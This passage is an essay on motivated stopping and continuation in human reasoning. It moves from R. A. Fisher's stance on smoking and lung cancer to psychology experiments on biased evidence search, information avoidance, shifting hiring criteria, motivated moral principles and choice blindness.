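Yudkowsky's main example of motivated continuation is R. A. Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics and denied that anyone had shown that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Yudkowsky says Fisher told Congress that correlation is not causation. He suggests that Fisher, who was himself a smoker, had a hidden motive to find the evidence insufficient because he consulted for tobacco firms.

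A minister's answer in Hansard (1957), the record of debates in the British Parliament, confirms that Fisher was a scientific consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers Standing Committee. The claim that he testified to Congress is doubtful. Yudkowsky gives no source for it, and the statements Fisher himself collected are British letters and two lectures first published in an American journal. Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, does warn against "arguing from correlation to causation", but those words come from a letter to the journal *Nature*.

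Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported in 1950 that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer, after comparing the smoking habits of people with and without the disease. Fisher wrote in 1957 that he had thought this a good case for further investigation, but that the investigation had since turned into "more confident exclamations". He suggested that the early stages of cancer might instead lead people to smoke, or that the same genes might dispose people both to smoke and to get cancer.

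Fisher also looked for evidence in pairs of German twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 24 per cent of identical pairs and 51 per cent of fraternal pairs. When critics objected that identical twins might copy each other, he produced data on 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, 23 of which had similar habits. This is decent evidence that genes affect smoking, but his explanation also required the same genes to cause lung cancer, and the twin data did not show that.

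Meanwhile, Fisher gave little weight to evidence that was already available. Lung cancer became six times as common among British men over 45 between 1930 and 1945, and a population's genes cannot change that quickly. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of Fisher's genetic hypothesis in the 1950s to such trends. Refuting it directly would have required a randomised trial lasting from youth to old age. The nearest substitute, a study of identical twin pairs in which only one twin smoked, was published in 1996.

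Fisher replied that he had never meant genes to explain the rise, and that smoking could not explain it either, because smoking had increased more among women while lung cancer had increased faster among men. He ignored the decades that lung cancer takes to develop. Men had taken up cigarettes a generation before women, and Fisher himself wrote that, under the theory he opposed, cancer follows "after a long interval". He could still say that one thing caused the rise and another caused the difference between smokers and non-smokers, but he then needed two explanations, while smoking could explain both.

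So Fisher did set a much higher standard for the unwelcome conclusion, but his reasons are less clear. Berridge (2006), in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, attributes Fisher's opposition partly to his views on statistics and partly to his libertarian politics. He thought people should have the data and draw their own conclusions, and he criticised Doll and Hill only after the *British Medical Journal* had called for efforts to discourage smoking. Gelman (2022), in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?*, quotes the epidemiologist Paul Stolley, who adds Fisher's fondness for smoking, his interest in genetics and his unfamiliarity with the methods of the cancer studies. Gelman also reports that the historian Robert Proctor suspects Fisher was simply naive. Fisher's fees may have influenced him, as Yudkowsky says, but there are enough other explanations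 that nobody can be confident the fees made the difference.

The British government is a better-documented case, because ministers and officials wrote their motives down. In November 1953 a government panel found a "strong presumption" that smoking caused lung cancer. Tobacco tax had supplied 16 per cent of central government revenue in 1950, and in January 1954 the health minister, Iain Macleod, wrote privately that the welfare state and much else depended on smoking. In February he told Parliament that smoking and lung cancer were connected, but he promised no action and said that more research was needed. In 1956 Harold Macmillan, then in charge of the budget, wrote in his diary that if people really believed smoking gave them cancer, "it's the end of the Budget". The government did not unambiguously support the findings until June 1957.

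Berridge warns against telling this as a story of heroes and villains. The statistical study of chronic disease was new, and air pollution was a serious rival explanation. Uncertainty can justify more research without justifying a delay in warning the public. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a habit is deadly, and that if it is, a warning would save 1,000 lives a year. Each year of delay then means 700 more deaths on average, and the extra research would have to be valuable enough to outweigh them. Research can also continue after a warning, and a government can withdraw the warning if it turns out to be wrong. Yudkowsky likewise says that evidence is often costly and slow to gather, that people can always change their minds later, and that there is no virtue in refusing to use the evidence they already have.

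Tobacco companies had more to gain from delay than Fisher did. Trinity College's *Fake News*, an online history of disinformation, describes how the companies called for more research to imply that the existing studies were inadequate. When someone does this on purpose, it is a tactic rather than a bias about when to stop, but it works because listeners find it hard to object to more research.

Three days after his essay on stopping, Yudkowsky accused his readers of motivated continuation in *A Case Study of Motivated Continuation*. He had asked them whether one person should suffer fifty years of torture to spare an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye, and many had questioned the dilemma instead of answering. According to a summary relayed in MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] A Case Study of Motivated Continuation*, the essay advises people to choose even when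 every option they can see is uncomfortable.

The readers in this case had no new evidence to wait for, so they could only prolong their own thinking. One of them, Shmi, admitted to leaning towards an uncomfortable answer and then looking for reasons to question the problem. After more thought, Shmi still chose against torture, not being confident enough in Yudkowsky's argument to inflict torture because of it. It is defensible to require high confidence here, because a mistake in the argument would have terrible consequences. But this would be a poor reason never to answer, since someone who really faced the choice and kept deliberating would be letting one of the two outcomes happen.

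## Do people stop looking when they like the answer?

Fisher's politics, his views on statistics and his liking for tobacco may also have influenced his judgment, so we can't tell how much his fees mattered. Experimenters can better isolate the effect of a motive, because they can show people the same evidence and change only which answer those people would like to be true.

### The test strip and the cards

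Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told students that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was bad news for students who hoped to see green. These students waited much longer before accepting the result, according to the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. They were also more likely to repeat the test.

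In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, one at a time, until they reached a firm conclusion. The information was damning. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept going, apparently hoping for something good. The difference could come from motivated stopping by those who disliked him, motivated continuation by those who liked him, or both.

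A more serious problem with the test strip is that most people are healthy. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have the deficiency and that the strip is wrong 10 per cent of the time. It then gives a bad result to 45 people who have the deficiency and to 95 who don't, so 68 per cent of the bad results are wrong. Of the 860 good results, only five are wrong. Anyone who understood this would repeat the test after a bad result and stop after a good one, whatever she hoped. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, raise the same difficulty about patients who seek a second opinion after a dire diagnosis. These patients may doubt the diagnosis because the disease is rare.

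Dawson and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by making the same claim threatening to some people and harmless to others. They used a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to pick the cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only about a fifth of people get this right, and a common mistake is to leave out the 7.

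In the first study, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. Each then chose two cards to test the hypothesis that people in one of these classes always die early. Of the students in that class, 46 per cent chose the right cards, compared with 10 per cent of the others. In the second study, 80 students tested stereotypes and could choose any number of cards. The success rate was 52 per cent for a negative stereotype about the student's own group and 16 per cent for everything else. Students did no better than usual with flattering stereotypes about their own group, so familiarity does not explain the difference.

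Almost everyone in both studies turned over the card corresponding to the E. The threatened students did better because they also chose the card that could refute the rule. So the experiments show that a wish can change where people look, but they do not measure for how long. Earlier work on the puzzle suggests that the threatened students were not simply trying harder to be right, since paying people for correct answers had done little to help.

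The first study is more convincing because prior beliefs are less likely to explain its result. Dawson and colleagues note that people do somewhat better at testing rules they already believe are false, and an Irish American who knows plenty of sober relatives has good reason to doubt that all Irish people are alcoholics. Few students are likely to have had a settled view about emotional lability and early death. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* later used a variant of the puzzle with claims about the 2012 American presidential election, and its results were less tidy. The effects depended on the combination of people's ideology, which candidate the claim favoured, and whether they answered before or after the vote.

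### Stopping early or weighing unfairly

A person may settle on a welcome answer too soon because she requires less evidence for it than for an unwelcome one. She can also do so while requiring the same amount for both, if she gives welcome evidence more weight than it deserves. Gesiarz and colleagues tried to separate these two causes.

Eighty-four people played 80 rounds of a game in which they watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each item had a 60 per cent chance of being a television in a television factory and a 40 per cent chance in a telephone factory. The computer picked the factory at random, with equal odds. Players could watch for as long as they liked before answering, and they gained points for a right answer and lost points for a wrong one. They had also each "invested" in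 one kind of factory. They received a bonus whenever a round took place there and paid a penalty whenever it took place in the other kind, whatever they answered. They therefore had a reason to hope for one factory but nothing to gain by falsely claiming to be in it.

Players said they were in the good factory, the one they hoped for, in 53.7 per cent of rounds, and they watched fewer items before saying so than before saying they were in the bad one. They mistook the bad factory for the good one 31 per cent of the time, and the good one for the bad one 25 per cent of the time. A second study with 92 people gave the same results.

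To find the source of the bias, Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model. It treats a judgement as a running tally that moves up and down, with some random noise, until it reaches one of two limits. The model has two places for a bias to enter:

- The starting point, z, is the tally's position before any evidence arrives. It runs from 0 at the unwelcome limit to 1 at the welcome one, so a neutral player starts at 0.5.
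- The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the tally moves towards a limit. If it is higher in the good factory than in the bad one, the player is treating welcome evidence as stronger.

Starting nearer the welcome limit is the same as needing less evidence to stop at the welcome answer than at the unwelcome one. The woman in the earlier arithmetic accepted a claim at a lead of one and rejected it at a deficit of five, so she began five sixths of the way from rejection to acceptance, a z of 0.83.

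Looking at more evidence corrects a head start for the preferred answer but can increase the error from uneven weighing. Suppose a player starts one item ahead but weighs everything fairly. After 20 welcome and 20 unwelcome items she is still only one ahead, and a long enough run of evidence will make that lead trivial. If she instead starts even but counts each welcome item as 1.1 and each unwelcome one as 1, she is two ahead after the same 40 items and four ahead after 80.

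The model fitted best when it included both a biased starting point and a biased drift. On a measure where lower is better and extra complexity is penalised, it scored 28,695 with neither bias, 28,534 with only a biased starting point, 28,521 with only a biased drift and 28,459 with both. The estimated starting point was 0.512. The starting point was biased towards the welcome answer for 62 per cent of players, and the drift was biased that way for 87 per cent.

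With a z of 0.512, the welcome limit is only about 5 per cent nearer than the unwelcome one, a much milder double standard than the woman's. That may be partly because the stakes were only one cent per hundred points. Still, the result suggests that someone who stops early on a welcome answer may be misreading the evidence as well as cutting the search short. If so, telling that person to look for longer would only partly fix the problem.

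These two biases can also occur without wishful thinking. In the experiment in *Rule-based and stimulus-based cues bias auditory decisions*, listeners who had a cue about which answer was more probable leaned towards it in both their starting points and their accumulation of evidence, although they had no reason to want it. The design of the factory game suggests that desire caused the biases there, because the welcome factory was no more common than the other, and players had 20 practice rounds in which they could see which factory they were in. A player might still have felt lucky and expected the good factory, but that expectation probably came from wanting it.

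Hoping for good news about the world in general may not be enough to produce a bias. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments with more than 1,500 people on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where one answer is plainly happier but does not concern the person answering. People did not trust the good news more than the bad, and the estimate was precise. These experiments measured belief rather than stopping, but the results are consistent with the first card study, in which people did not search any better when the cards predicted an early death for others.

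### Fishing for good news

In the enzyme test and the factory game, people learn about themselves or their luck. To understand what people value, it is more useful to watch them search when the answer affects someone else.

In the experiments in *Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2026), people chose between options that affected others. They knew which option paid them more, and could gather information, one piece at a time, about whether that option would hurt someone. Chen and Heese found that a selfish motive made people more likely to keep looking when the information so far suggested harm, and more likely to stop when it suggested none. According to an online appendix by Heese, the comparison accounts for the accuracy of people's beliefs, their general generosity, their score on a reasoning test and how long they had already searched. In *What Prompts Decision Makers to Stop Collecting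 Relevant Information?*, Chen describes those who keep looking as searching for excuses to behave selfishly.

Chen and Heese found no evidence that the selfish motive left other people worse off, and their analysis suggests that the search for excuses explains why. Someone who keeps looking for an excuse after bad news also collects more evidence, and some of it will confirm the harm so clearly that she gives up the selfish option. In the stopping arithmetic, too, motivated continuation on its own made the woman right more often.

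Chen and Heese explain the pattern by two motives, a wish to act selfishly and a wish to think well of oneself. Someone who openly weighs her own gain against harm to another person could produce much the same pattern. Suppose she gains $1 from the selfish option and would count harm to the other person as a loss of $1.50. She should take the dollar unless the probability of harm is above two thirds. She starts at 50 per cent, and each piece of evidence is right 60 per cent of the time. After one piece of bad news she is at 60 per cent, and a second would take her to 69 per cent and change her choice. After one piece of good news she is at 40 per cent, and it would take three pieces of bad news in a row to change her choice. It makes sense for her to look further in the first case and stop in the second, and she isn't deceiving herself. Her search still shows how much she cares about the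 other person, and it is evidence against her if she claims to care about nothing else.

People also stop early when they are attached to a first impression, whether or not they welcome it. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people assessed candidates and could ask for more information before their final evaluation. Those who didn't ask had relied twice as heavily on group differences in their first assessments as those who did, and their final evaluations were also more biased. So the people with the most to learn about the individual candidate were the least likely to seek more information. They may have stopped because they liked their first answer or merely because they were sure of it. If they were merely sure, they made a mistake about the evidence, but not because they wanted a particular answer.

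### Declining to know

Sometimes people respond to bad news by looking away. *The ostrich effect* models investors who follow their investments closely after good preliminary news and "put their heads in the sand" after bad. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) likewise argues that people seek out information they enjoy thinking about and avoid information they don't. With the test strip, however, bad news made people look for longer. The difference is probably that the students could still hope to overturn their result, whereas an investor who knows the market has fallen expects to learn only how much she has lost.

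People can also decline to look before they have any news. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang first gave students a choice between two options. Option A paid the student $6 and a stranger $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Fourteen of 19 chose B. In a second version, the student's own payoffs were the same, but she did not know what the stranger would get. Half the time the stranger's payoffs were also the same, and half the time they were swapped, so that A paid the stranger $5 and B paid $1, making A better for both of them. She could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost.

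Fourteen of the 32 students did not click. Among the 16 students whose payments conflicted with the stranger's, only six chose the option that was fair to the stranger.

These choices are hard to square with a simple concern for the stranger. Suppose the chooser's utility is her own payment plus w times the stranger's:

U = own + w × other's

When the payments conflict, the equal split is worth 5 + 5w to her and the selfish option 6 + w, so she prefers the equal split if w is more than 1/4. If she does not click, the stranger can expect $3 from either option, and she should take the $6. Clicking lets her switch in the half of cases where the payments conflict, and each switch gains her 4w − 1. The information is therefore worth

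(4w − 1)/2

to anyone with a w above 1/4. For someone who values the stranger's dollar at half her own, that is 50 cents for a free click. For someone with a lower w it is worth nothing, but it never does harm.

Everyone who would choose the equal split in the first version should therefore click in the second. If the two groups were alike, we would expect about 12 of the 16 students facing a conflict to choose the equal split, but only six did. Some of the apparent concern for the stranger in the first version must have been something else, such as a wish not to look unfair, even to oneself. A student of this kind can truthfully say that she did not know she was hurting anyone, but she stayed ignorant so that she could take the $6.

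Samples this small can exaggerate effects. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. Forty per cent avoided the information, close to the original figure. But the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop in the original experiment.

Not all of the 40 per cent who avoid the information are looking for an excuse. Someone who would take the $6 anyway has no use for the information and may not bother to click. People who chose to find out the consequences were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who were told without asking, which suggests that generous people are more likely to look. But this difference in who looks can't explain the 15.6-point drop in generosity, because people who would be selfish either way don't change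 the total. If people who look behave as they would if they were told, then roughly 16 out of every 100 people are generous when they know the consequences and selfish when they can avoid knowing. Another 24 avoid the information but would make the same choice if they had it. Some of the 16 may be careless, but Vu and colleagues find the evidence consistent with people seeking excuses to protect their self-image.

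### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects the demand that people examine welcome and unwelcome evidence equally hard. Taber and Lodge (2006) describe a similar demand in standard models of good judgement, which require people to collect and integrate new evidence independently of what they already believe.

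Kelly starts from a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Both sides became more convinced of their original views. According to Edwards and Smith (1996), Lord and colleagues suggested that this happened because people take arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that don't.

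Kelly thinks it can be reasonable to examine unexpected results more closely than expected ones. Nobody calls a scientist biased for moving on when she gets the reading she expected but checking her equipment when a reading contradicts a well-supported theory. Her time is limited, and a surprising result is more likely to contain a mistake. If she finds one, she has learned something real about the evidence and should take it into account. How strongly a study supports a conclusion also depends partly on what other explanations one can think of for its results, and people who examine a study more closely usually think of more.

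Suppose a sound study reaches the right conclusion two times in three, and a flawed one is right half the time. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty are both undecided about whether it deters murder. They read two studies, one concluding that it does and the other that it doesn't. The supporter is suspicious of the study against deterrence, checks only that one, and finds a real flaw. She gives it no weight, takes the other study at face value, and ends with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of deterrence. The opponent checks only the study for deterrence, finds a real flaw there, and ends with odds of 2 to 1 against.

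If each reader knows that she checked only one study, she is still wrong to take the other at face value. If checking reveals a flaw in 60 per cent of such studies, the unchecked one deserves a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 instead of 2. She has filtered her own evidence and should allow for that, as she would if an advocate had selected it. After that correction the two readers still move apart, but much less. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) presents a mathematical version of the case for unequal scrutiny, in which fully rational people can examine a piece of evidence superficially or closely. People with different starting beliefs choose differently, so the same evidence can move their beliefs further apart.

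Kelly's defence supports checking evidence because it is surprising, but not merely because it is unwelcome. Surprising evidence is usually also unwelcome, since people mostly believe things they are comfortable believing, so an experiment can exclude his reading only if it separates the two. The test strip experiment does not, because a rare disease is both surprising and unwelcome. The second card study and the experiment on evaluating candidates do not exclude his reading either. The first card study largely excludes it, and the factory game does so more clearly, with equal odds and a reward for accuracy. The experiments on avoiding information also exclude it, because the chooser has nothing surprising to check and turns down a free fact. Chen and Heese's comparison makes surprise an unlikely explanation too, since a person's own payment doesn't indicate whether a stranger will be hurt,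 but it does not rule out the open trade-off.

Vohs and colleagues (2019) studied how people judge results from the Implicit Association Test, a computer test of attitudes towards other groups. People thought a flattering result more valid when it was about themselves than when it was about someone else, and an unflattering one less valid. They may have expected to do well, and so had reason to doubt a test that disagreed, or they may have wanted the flattering result to be true. In a sixth experiment designed to separate expectation from motivation, the researchers found evidence for motivation.

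## Do the principles people state produce their judgements?

People usually defend a judgement by citing a principle, such as the idea that the best-qualified applicant should get the job, rather than by saying they wanted to reach it. It then sounds as if the principle came first. To test this, psychologists change something the principle treats as irrelevant and see whether people still state the same principle.

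The method goes back to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot report the causes of their choices. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers choosing each one rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

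If position had made no difference, about 25 per cent of shoppers would have chosen each pair. The two pairs on the right together got 21 points more than the expected 50 per cent, so at least 21 shoppers in every 100 chose a pair they would otherwise have passed over, but nobody can tell which shoppers these were. A shopper who said that her pair felt softest may also have been partly right, because the last pair she handled might really have felt softer.

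Later researchers have asked people for their principles as well as their choices. They randomly assign people to groups and vary the hidden cause between the groups. If the principle came before the choice and the cause has no bearing on it, the groups should endorse it equally.

### What a police chief needs

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen applied this method to hiring in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked people to evaluate applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise, with experience of rough neighbourhoods but little schooling or administrative skill, while others were well educated but had spent less time on the street. Uhlmann and Cohen varied whether a man or a woman had each set of credentials.

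Uhlmann and Cohen found that evaluators who favoured a man changed their view of what the job required, giving more weight to credentials that the male applicant happened to have. They did not find that evaluators misjudged the applicants themselves, for example by thinking a woman less streetwise than a man with the same file. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, the bias favoured women.

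Invented scores show why this is hard to detect. Suppose one applicant scores 9 for street experience and 5 for education, and the other scores 5 and 9. An evaluator who gives street experience 60 per cent of the weight gets totals of 7.4 and 6.6, so the first applicant wins. If she gives education 60 per cent, the second applicant wins by the same margin. Either weighting is reasonable for choosing a police chief, and either way she can truthfully say that she chose the applicant with the higher total. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares her with evaluators who saw the same credentials with the applicants' sexes swapped, and finds that evaluators give more weight to whichever credential the man is stronger in.

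In the third study, some evaluators committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. If evaluators had simply chosen the man and then described the job to suit him, committing to criteria beforehand would have taken away that justification, but they could still have hired him on some other ground. They did not, so changing the criteria probably helped to produce the decision.

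That makes the evaluators different from the friend with the jewelled laptop, whose talk of jobs came too late to affect anything. The evaluators' preference for one sex affected their criterion, which then affected their choice. Alternatively, committing to a criterion may have made them more careful, or afraid of looking inconsistent.

Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley had found something similar in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004). Their participants chose between two applicants for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. When the files did not give the applicants' sex, about three quarters chose the better-educated one, and about as many did so when that applicant was a man. When the better-educated applicant was a woman, fewer than half chose her, and fewer people said that education was the most important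 qualification. Comparison with the files that omitted sex shows that people gave education less weight when the woman had more of it, rather than giving it extra weight when the man did.

People can bend their criteria more easily when the facts are uncertain. Christopher Hsee, who studies judgement and decision-making, called this elastic justification in the 1990s. He gave people choices in which one option was better on the factor that was supposed to decide the choice, while the other had some irrelevant attraction. The attraction had more influence when the relevant factor was uncertain. Suppose a manager knows that one applicant would sell 60 cars a year and a more charming rival would sell 50. If she hires the rival, she has to admit that she is giving up ten sales a year for charm. But if she knows only that the first would sell between 40 and 80 and the second between 30 and 70,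 she can tell herself that the charming one will probably sell 65.

The preference for men in the police chief study may have faded since 2005. In *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (2023), Michael Schaerer and colleagues, including Uhlmann, pooled 85 field experiments on hiring. They found that from about 2009 employers no longer preferred men, even in jobs stereotyped as male, but still preferred women in jobs stereotyped as female. A repeat of the police chief study today might therefore find no bias, but that would tell us little about whether evaluators redefine merit when they do have a favourite.

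### Whose life may be sacrificed

People may care more about their moral principles than about the requirements for a police chief. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) tested whether people also change their moral principles to suit the judgement they want. The study looked at consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their consequences are. Its rival, deontology, holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even if they lead to a better result.

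They first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count when deciding whether to harm that person for a greater good. Eighty-seven per cent said race should not count, and the same proportion said nationality should not. The students' politics made no reliable difference to these answers.

In the first experiment, 88 students read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. For half the students, the victim was Tyrone Payton, and his death saved members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was Chip Ellsworth III, and his death saved members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated the act itself and some general statements, including one that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberals gave more consequentialist answers when the victim was Chip. More conservative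 students showed no reliable difference.

The second experiment is cleaner because only the victim's name changed. The 176 participants judged whether someone should throw a dying man off an overcrowded lifeboat, and liberals were again more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone. Of the participants who were members of the public, 92 per cent said they would not have answered differently if the victim had been of another race. The name Chip Ellsworth III suggests inherited money as well as whiteness, so some liberals may have been reacting to class, though few people would say that class should decide who drowns.

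To check whether liberals believe, on reflection, that past injustice gives them more reason to protect a Black man, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both trolley stories, one after the other. If the students had thought race was relevant, they should have answered the two differently. Their answers were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98, and every student wrote that race should not be a factor. Liberals who read about Tyrone first rejected sacrificing him and then rejected sacrificing Chip, while those who read about Chip first were more willing to accept both sacrifices.

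The students were clearly consistent, but the evidence that the first name mattered is weaker than it looks. The reported test appears to treat the 76 answers as separate observations, although each person's two answers were nearly the same. Counting people instead would lower the test statistic from 4.8 to about 2.4, which is not significant.

The fourth experiment, with 144 students, showed that conservatives can do the same. They were more willing to accept civilian deaths in Iraq when an American attack killed Iraqis than when an Iraqi attack killed Americans, while liberals showed no reliable difference. But the two cases differ in who attacks as well as in who dies. A conservative who thought the American cause was just could apply consequentialism evenly and still judge the attacks differently, because she expected the American one to do more good.

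In the last experiment, Uhlmann and colleagues tried to create the preference. They had 92 students unscramble sentences that contained either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or multicultural ones, such as "diversity" and "equal". When the victims were Iraqi, the patriotic group scored 4.17 on a seven-point scale of consequentialism and the multicultural group 3.59. When the victims were American, the groups did not differ reliably. This experiment would be the best evidence of the five, since the experimenters assigned the motive at random, but the technique has a poor record. More than twenty laboratories repeated one of the classic studies behind it, by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer, and reported an effect close to zero in 2018.

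The results are also statistically fragile. In four of the five experiments, the key p-value was between about 0.03 and 0.05. If each experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, only about one significant result in ten would fall in that range. Four such results in five experiments suggest that the effects are smaller than they appear, or that less successful analyses went unreported.

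Uhlmann and colleagues also combined ratings of the particular act and ratings of the general statements into one score. A liberal who thought worse of sacrificing Tyrone but did not change her mind about any principle would still have a lower score. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the victim affects people's moral verdicts than that the victim affects their general principles.

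### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers might do better, since they spend their working lives stating principles and testing them against examples. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. They presented well-known cases in pairs and varied the order within each pair.

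In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a side track where it kills one. In Push, someone stops the boxcar by shoving a heavy man into its path. Most people think pushing the man is wrong, and many think flipping the switch is acceptable. But people who read Push first tend to condemn both, while people who read Switch first often approve of it and still condemn Push. Among the philosophers, 73 per cent rated the two cases alike when Push came first, compared with 54 per cent when Switch did. The order affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

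The usual defence of treating the two cases differently is the doctrine of the double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The man's death in Push is the means of saving the five, while the death in Switch is a side effect. At the end of the questionnaire, the researchers asked whether using one person's death as a means is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing it as a side effect.

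Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read Push first. The gap was wider when a second pair of cases came in an order that encouraged the same kind of answer. These cases were about moral luck, for example whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is worse than one who hits a tree. When the order of both pairs encouraged people to distinguish between the cases, 70 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28 per cent when both orders were reversed. Among people with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

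All of these philosophers had read the same cases by the time they answered. Taken at face value, a 42-point gap means that at least 42 in every 100 would have answered differently if the cases had come in the other order. Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophical skill in such cases is mostly skill in choosing principles to rationalise judgements that have other causes.

A reader, Jeremy Pierce, objected that looking for the principle behind one's judgements is a respectable way of doing ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way may well be true, but he was troubled that the judgements had depended on something the philosophers themselves would not accept as relevant.

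In the first study, the order of cases affected philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine and of a principle about moral luck, but not of one about acts and omissions. Non-philosophers showed the reverse pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers made half of them wait 15 seconds before answering and asked that half to think of arguments on both sides and of other versions of the case.

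The order of the cases still strongly affected how people judged them. Across the whole sample, 45 per cent rated Push and Switch alike when Push came first, compared with 24 per cent when Switch came first. Neither the delay nor expertise reduced the effect. But philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine hardly changed with the order. It was 59 per cent when Switch came first and 62 per cent when Switch came second, and the margin of error rules out a repeat of the earlier 16-point shift.

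This is not quite a failed replication, because only 66 of the philosophers took the questionnaire under conditions close to the original ones and had not heard of the earlier research, which is too few to settle the matter. The later questionnaire also put two cases about disasters between the boxcar cases and the question about the doctrine, so some people may no longer have connected the two. Still, an effect that disappears with such changes can hardly explain most of what philosophers believe about the doctrine.

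One predicted effect on principles did appear. In a version called Drop, someone pulls a lever and the victim falls through a trapdoor, so nobody touches him. Among philosophers, 32 per cent of those who had read Drop said that it was morally better to harm one person to help several face to face than impersonally, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read Push. But someone who has just imagined shoving a man to his death has a relevant example in mind, and it may be reasonable to take it into account.

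### Defending an answer one never gave

In all of these experiments, the stated principle may have played some part in the judgement. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University found a way to exclude this by asking people to explain choices they had not made. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained the choice while holding the picture. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes how, in three rounds out of 15, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, a failure that Johansson and Hall call choice blindness. Some of them then explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

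The same trick works with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a paper questionnaire that secretly reversed two of a person's answers before she discussed them. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers to make them appear to support the opposing side. The voters detected at most 22 per cent of the changes, and 92 per cent of them accepted an overall score based on the altered answers.

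An argument for the reversed answer cannot have produced the original one, but it may draw on considerations the person had already weighed. Someone who narrowly supports a ban has thought of reasons against it, and can give them when her questionnaire appears to show that she opposes it. *Depolarizing American voters*, which applied the technique in the United States, suggests that participants treat their answers as behaviour from which they infer what their reasons must have been.

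People do seem to retain some trace of their original answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik and colleagues, 2017) found that participants in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the change. Unlike the Swedish voters, they did not change how they intended to vote. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues reported in 2013 that people noticed about 80 per cent of swapped faces if an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen, compared with about a third without such help. The reasons people give quickly to a stranger may therefore be a poor guide to what they could report with more effort.

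The experiment with swapped faces also leaves open whether people invent reasons for choices they did make. Johansson and colleagues tried to answer this by comparing explanations of swapped faces with explanations of real choices. People were about as specific and as certain in both, so a listener cannot tell from those qualities whether an explanation describes what happened. But the similarity does not show that people invent both kinds of explanation, because a true account and an invented one may sound alike.

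### Running out of reasons

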